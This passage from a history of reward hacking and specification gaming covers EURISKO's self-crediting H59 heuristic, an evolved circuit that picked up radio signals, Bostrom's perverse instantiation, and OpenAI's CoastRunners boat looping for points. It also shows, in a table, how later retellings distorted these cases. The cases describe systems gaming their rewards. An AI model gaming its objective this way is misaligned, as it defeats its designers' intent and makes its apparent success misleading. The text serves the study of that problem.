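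Some people took the possibility of runaway improvement seriously enough to worry about EURISKO's code. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, a LessWrong discussion that had begun by early 2010, one participant was glad that Lenat had not published the code and thought that rebuilding the program would be no service to humanity. Another, who had just tried to work through Lenat's papers, told the others to "stop worrying for the moment". Nobody has publicly reported any runaway improvement since the source code turned up in 2023.

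### Evolved circuits in *Superintelligence*

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought several recorded cases to a much wider audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed Eurisko's victories in a table of game-playing programs and noted that its play was superhuman only in collaboration with a human. He used evolved electronic circuits to argue that even a program that only searches for solutions can be dangerous.

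Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described one of these circuits in 2002. They had been trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls regularly, from transistors and without the capacitors engineers normally use. The algorithm found a circuit with the right kind of output, but this circuit used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio waves from nearby computers, and amplified them instead of generating the signal itself.

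The fitness function measured the circuit's output but not its source. The circuit would have lost its signal if it had been moved away from the computers. Bostrom inferred that a powerful search may satisfy a formal criterion in ways its users never considered, and that some of those ways could be harmful. The circuit supports the first part of this inference well, because the algorithm used something in the laboratory that its makers had not thought of as part of the problem. A circuit of a few transistors can't establish the second part, because the danger depends on how capable the search is and what it can affect.

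Bostrom still relied on invented cases for his most serious warnings. He used the term "perverse instantiation" for a plan that meets a stated goal but violates the intentions of the people who set it. In one example, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. The AI takes its instructions literally, as the magic Wiener described did.

### What changed in the retelling

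Accounts of the cases became shorter as writers repeated them, and some of the details changed. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, who later co-wrote DeepMind's post on specification gaming, started a public list that described most examples in a sentence or two. Her list is useful for finding sources, but several of its summaries differ from the original accounts.

| Case | Account by the researchers | Later version |
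|---|---|---|
| H59 | A heuristic added its name to highly rated conjectures | Omohundro has it add its name to highly rated rules; Krakovna's list calls it a game-playing agent |
| Eurisko's fleets | Armoured ships in 1981, fast ones in 1982; most of the credit to Lenat | Krakovna's list has a great many stationary, defenceless ships, and no mention of Lenat's share |
| Simulated bicycle | Circles around the starting point | Krakovna's list has circles around the goal |
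| Evolved "radio" | The task was to oscillate | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) has a circuit that was meant to keep time |

Omohundro's small change to H59 alters the mechanism. In Lenat's version, the rule depended on other rules to supply good conjectures. If it searched for highly rated rules instead, as in Omohundro's retelling, it would eventually find itself among them and could claim credit for its own discovery, which might raise its score again.

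The description of the ships as stationary and defenceless resembles what Lenat told Malcolm Gladwell nearly thirty years later, so this error may have come from Lenat's own memory.

Placing the bicycle's circles around the goal makes the story neater, but anyone who tried to rebuild the case from that version would get the wrong mechanism. The radio case has been distorted less. Describing the intended circuit as a timekeeper is loosely accurate, since a steady oscillation can be used to keep time, but the popular name "evolved radio" may lead people to think that Bird and Layzell had asked for a radio.

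Most retellings also omit the later fixes, which makes the cases sound more like unsolved problems than they were. The omission favours arguments that AI is dangerous, but a one-sentence summary would probably leave out the fix whatever the writer believed about the danger.

### From wireheading to specification gaming

Two 2016 publications moved the subject from speculation about future minds towards ordinary machine-learning research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities, described five practical problems and called one of them reward hacking. The paper popularized the term, which covered both agents that tamper with their reward and agents that exploit a badly written one, so it applied to both H59 and the bicycle.

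Amodei and his colleagues also predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments became more complex, a prediction earlier engineers had mostly not made. They noted that it had already appeared in a variety of fields, and their examples included evolved circuits. This was a better use of the old cases than treating any one of them as a miniature catastrophe, because similar faults in unrelated systems suggest a common cause.

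In December 2016 Jack Clark and Amodei published an example of their own at OpenAI. They had trained an agent to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, with the game's score as its reward. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished, but the agent scored about 20 percent more than human players did on average.

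The boat was caught in the same kind of reward loop as the soccer agent that stayed beside the ball. It became much better known, partly because OpenAI published a video in which the boat was plainly not racing. Clark and Amodei also had better evidence than Ng and colleagues had for the soccer agent, because they had trained the boat themselves and could compare its score with those of people who played as intended.

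The term "specification gaming" spread with Krakovna's list and DeepMind's 2020 post. It is broader than "reward hacking" and draws attention to what the designer wrote. The older term "wireheading" suggests a creature that craves stimulation, so it poorly describes a heuristic that wrote its name in a list.

The early cases still appear in recent papers, usually as brief illustrations. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the bicycle as circling the goal, and *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes Eurisko's single self-crediting rule as several rules. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's 2026 experiment is more informative than either mention because it tested a reward much like the bicycle's on new agents.
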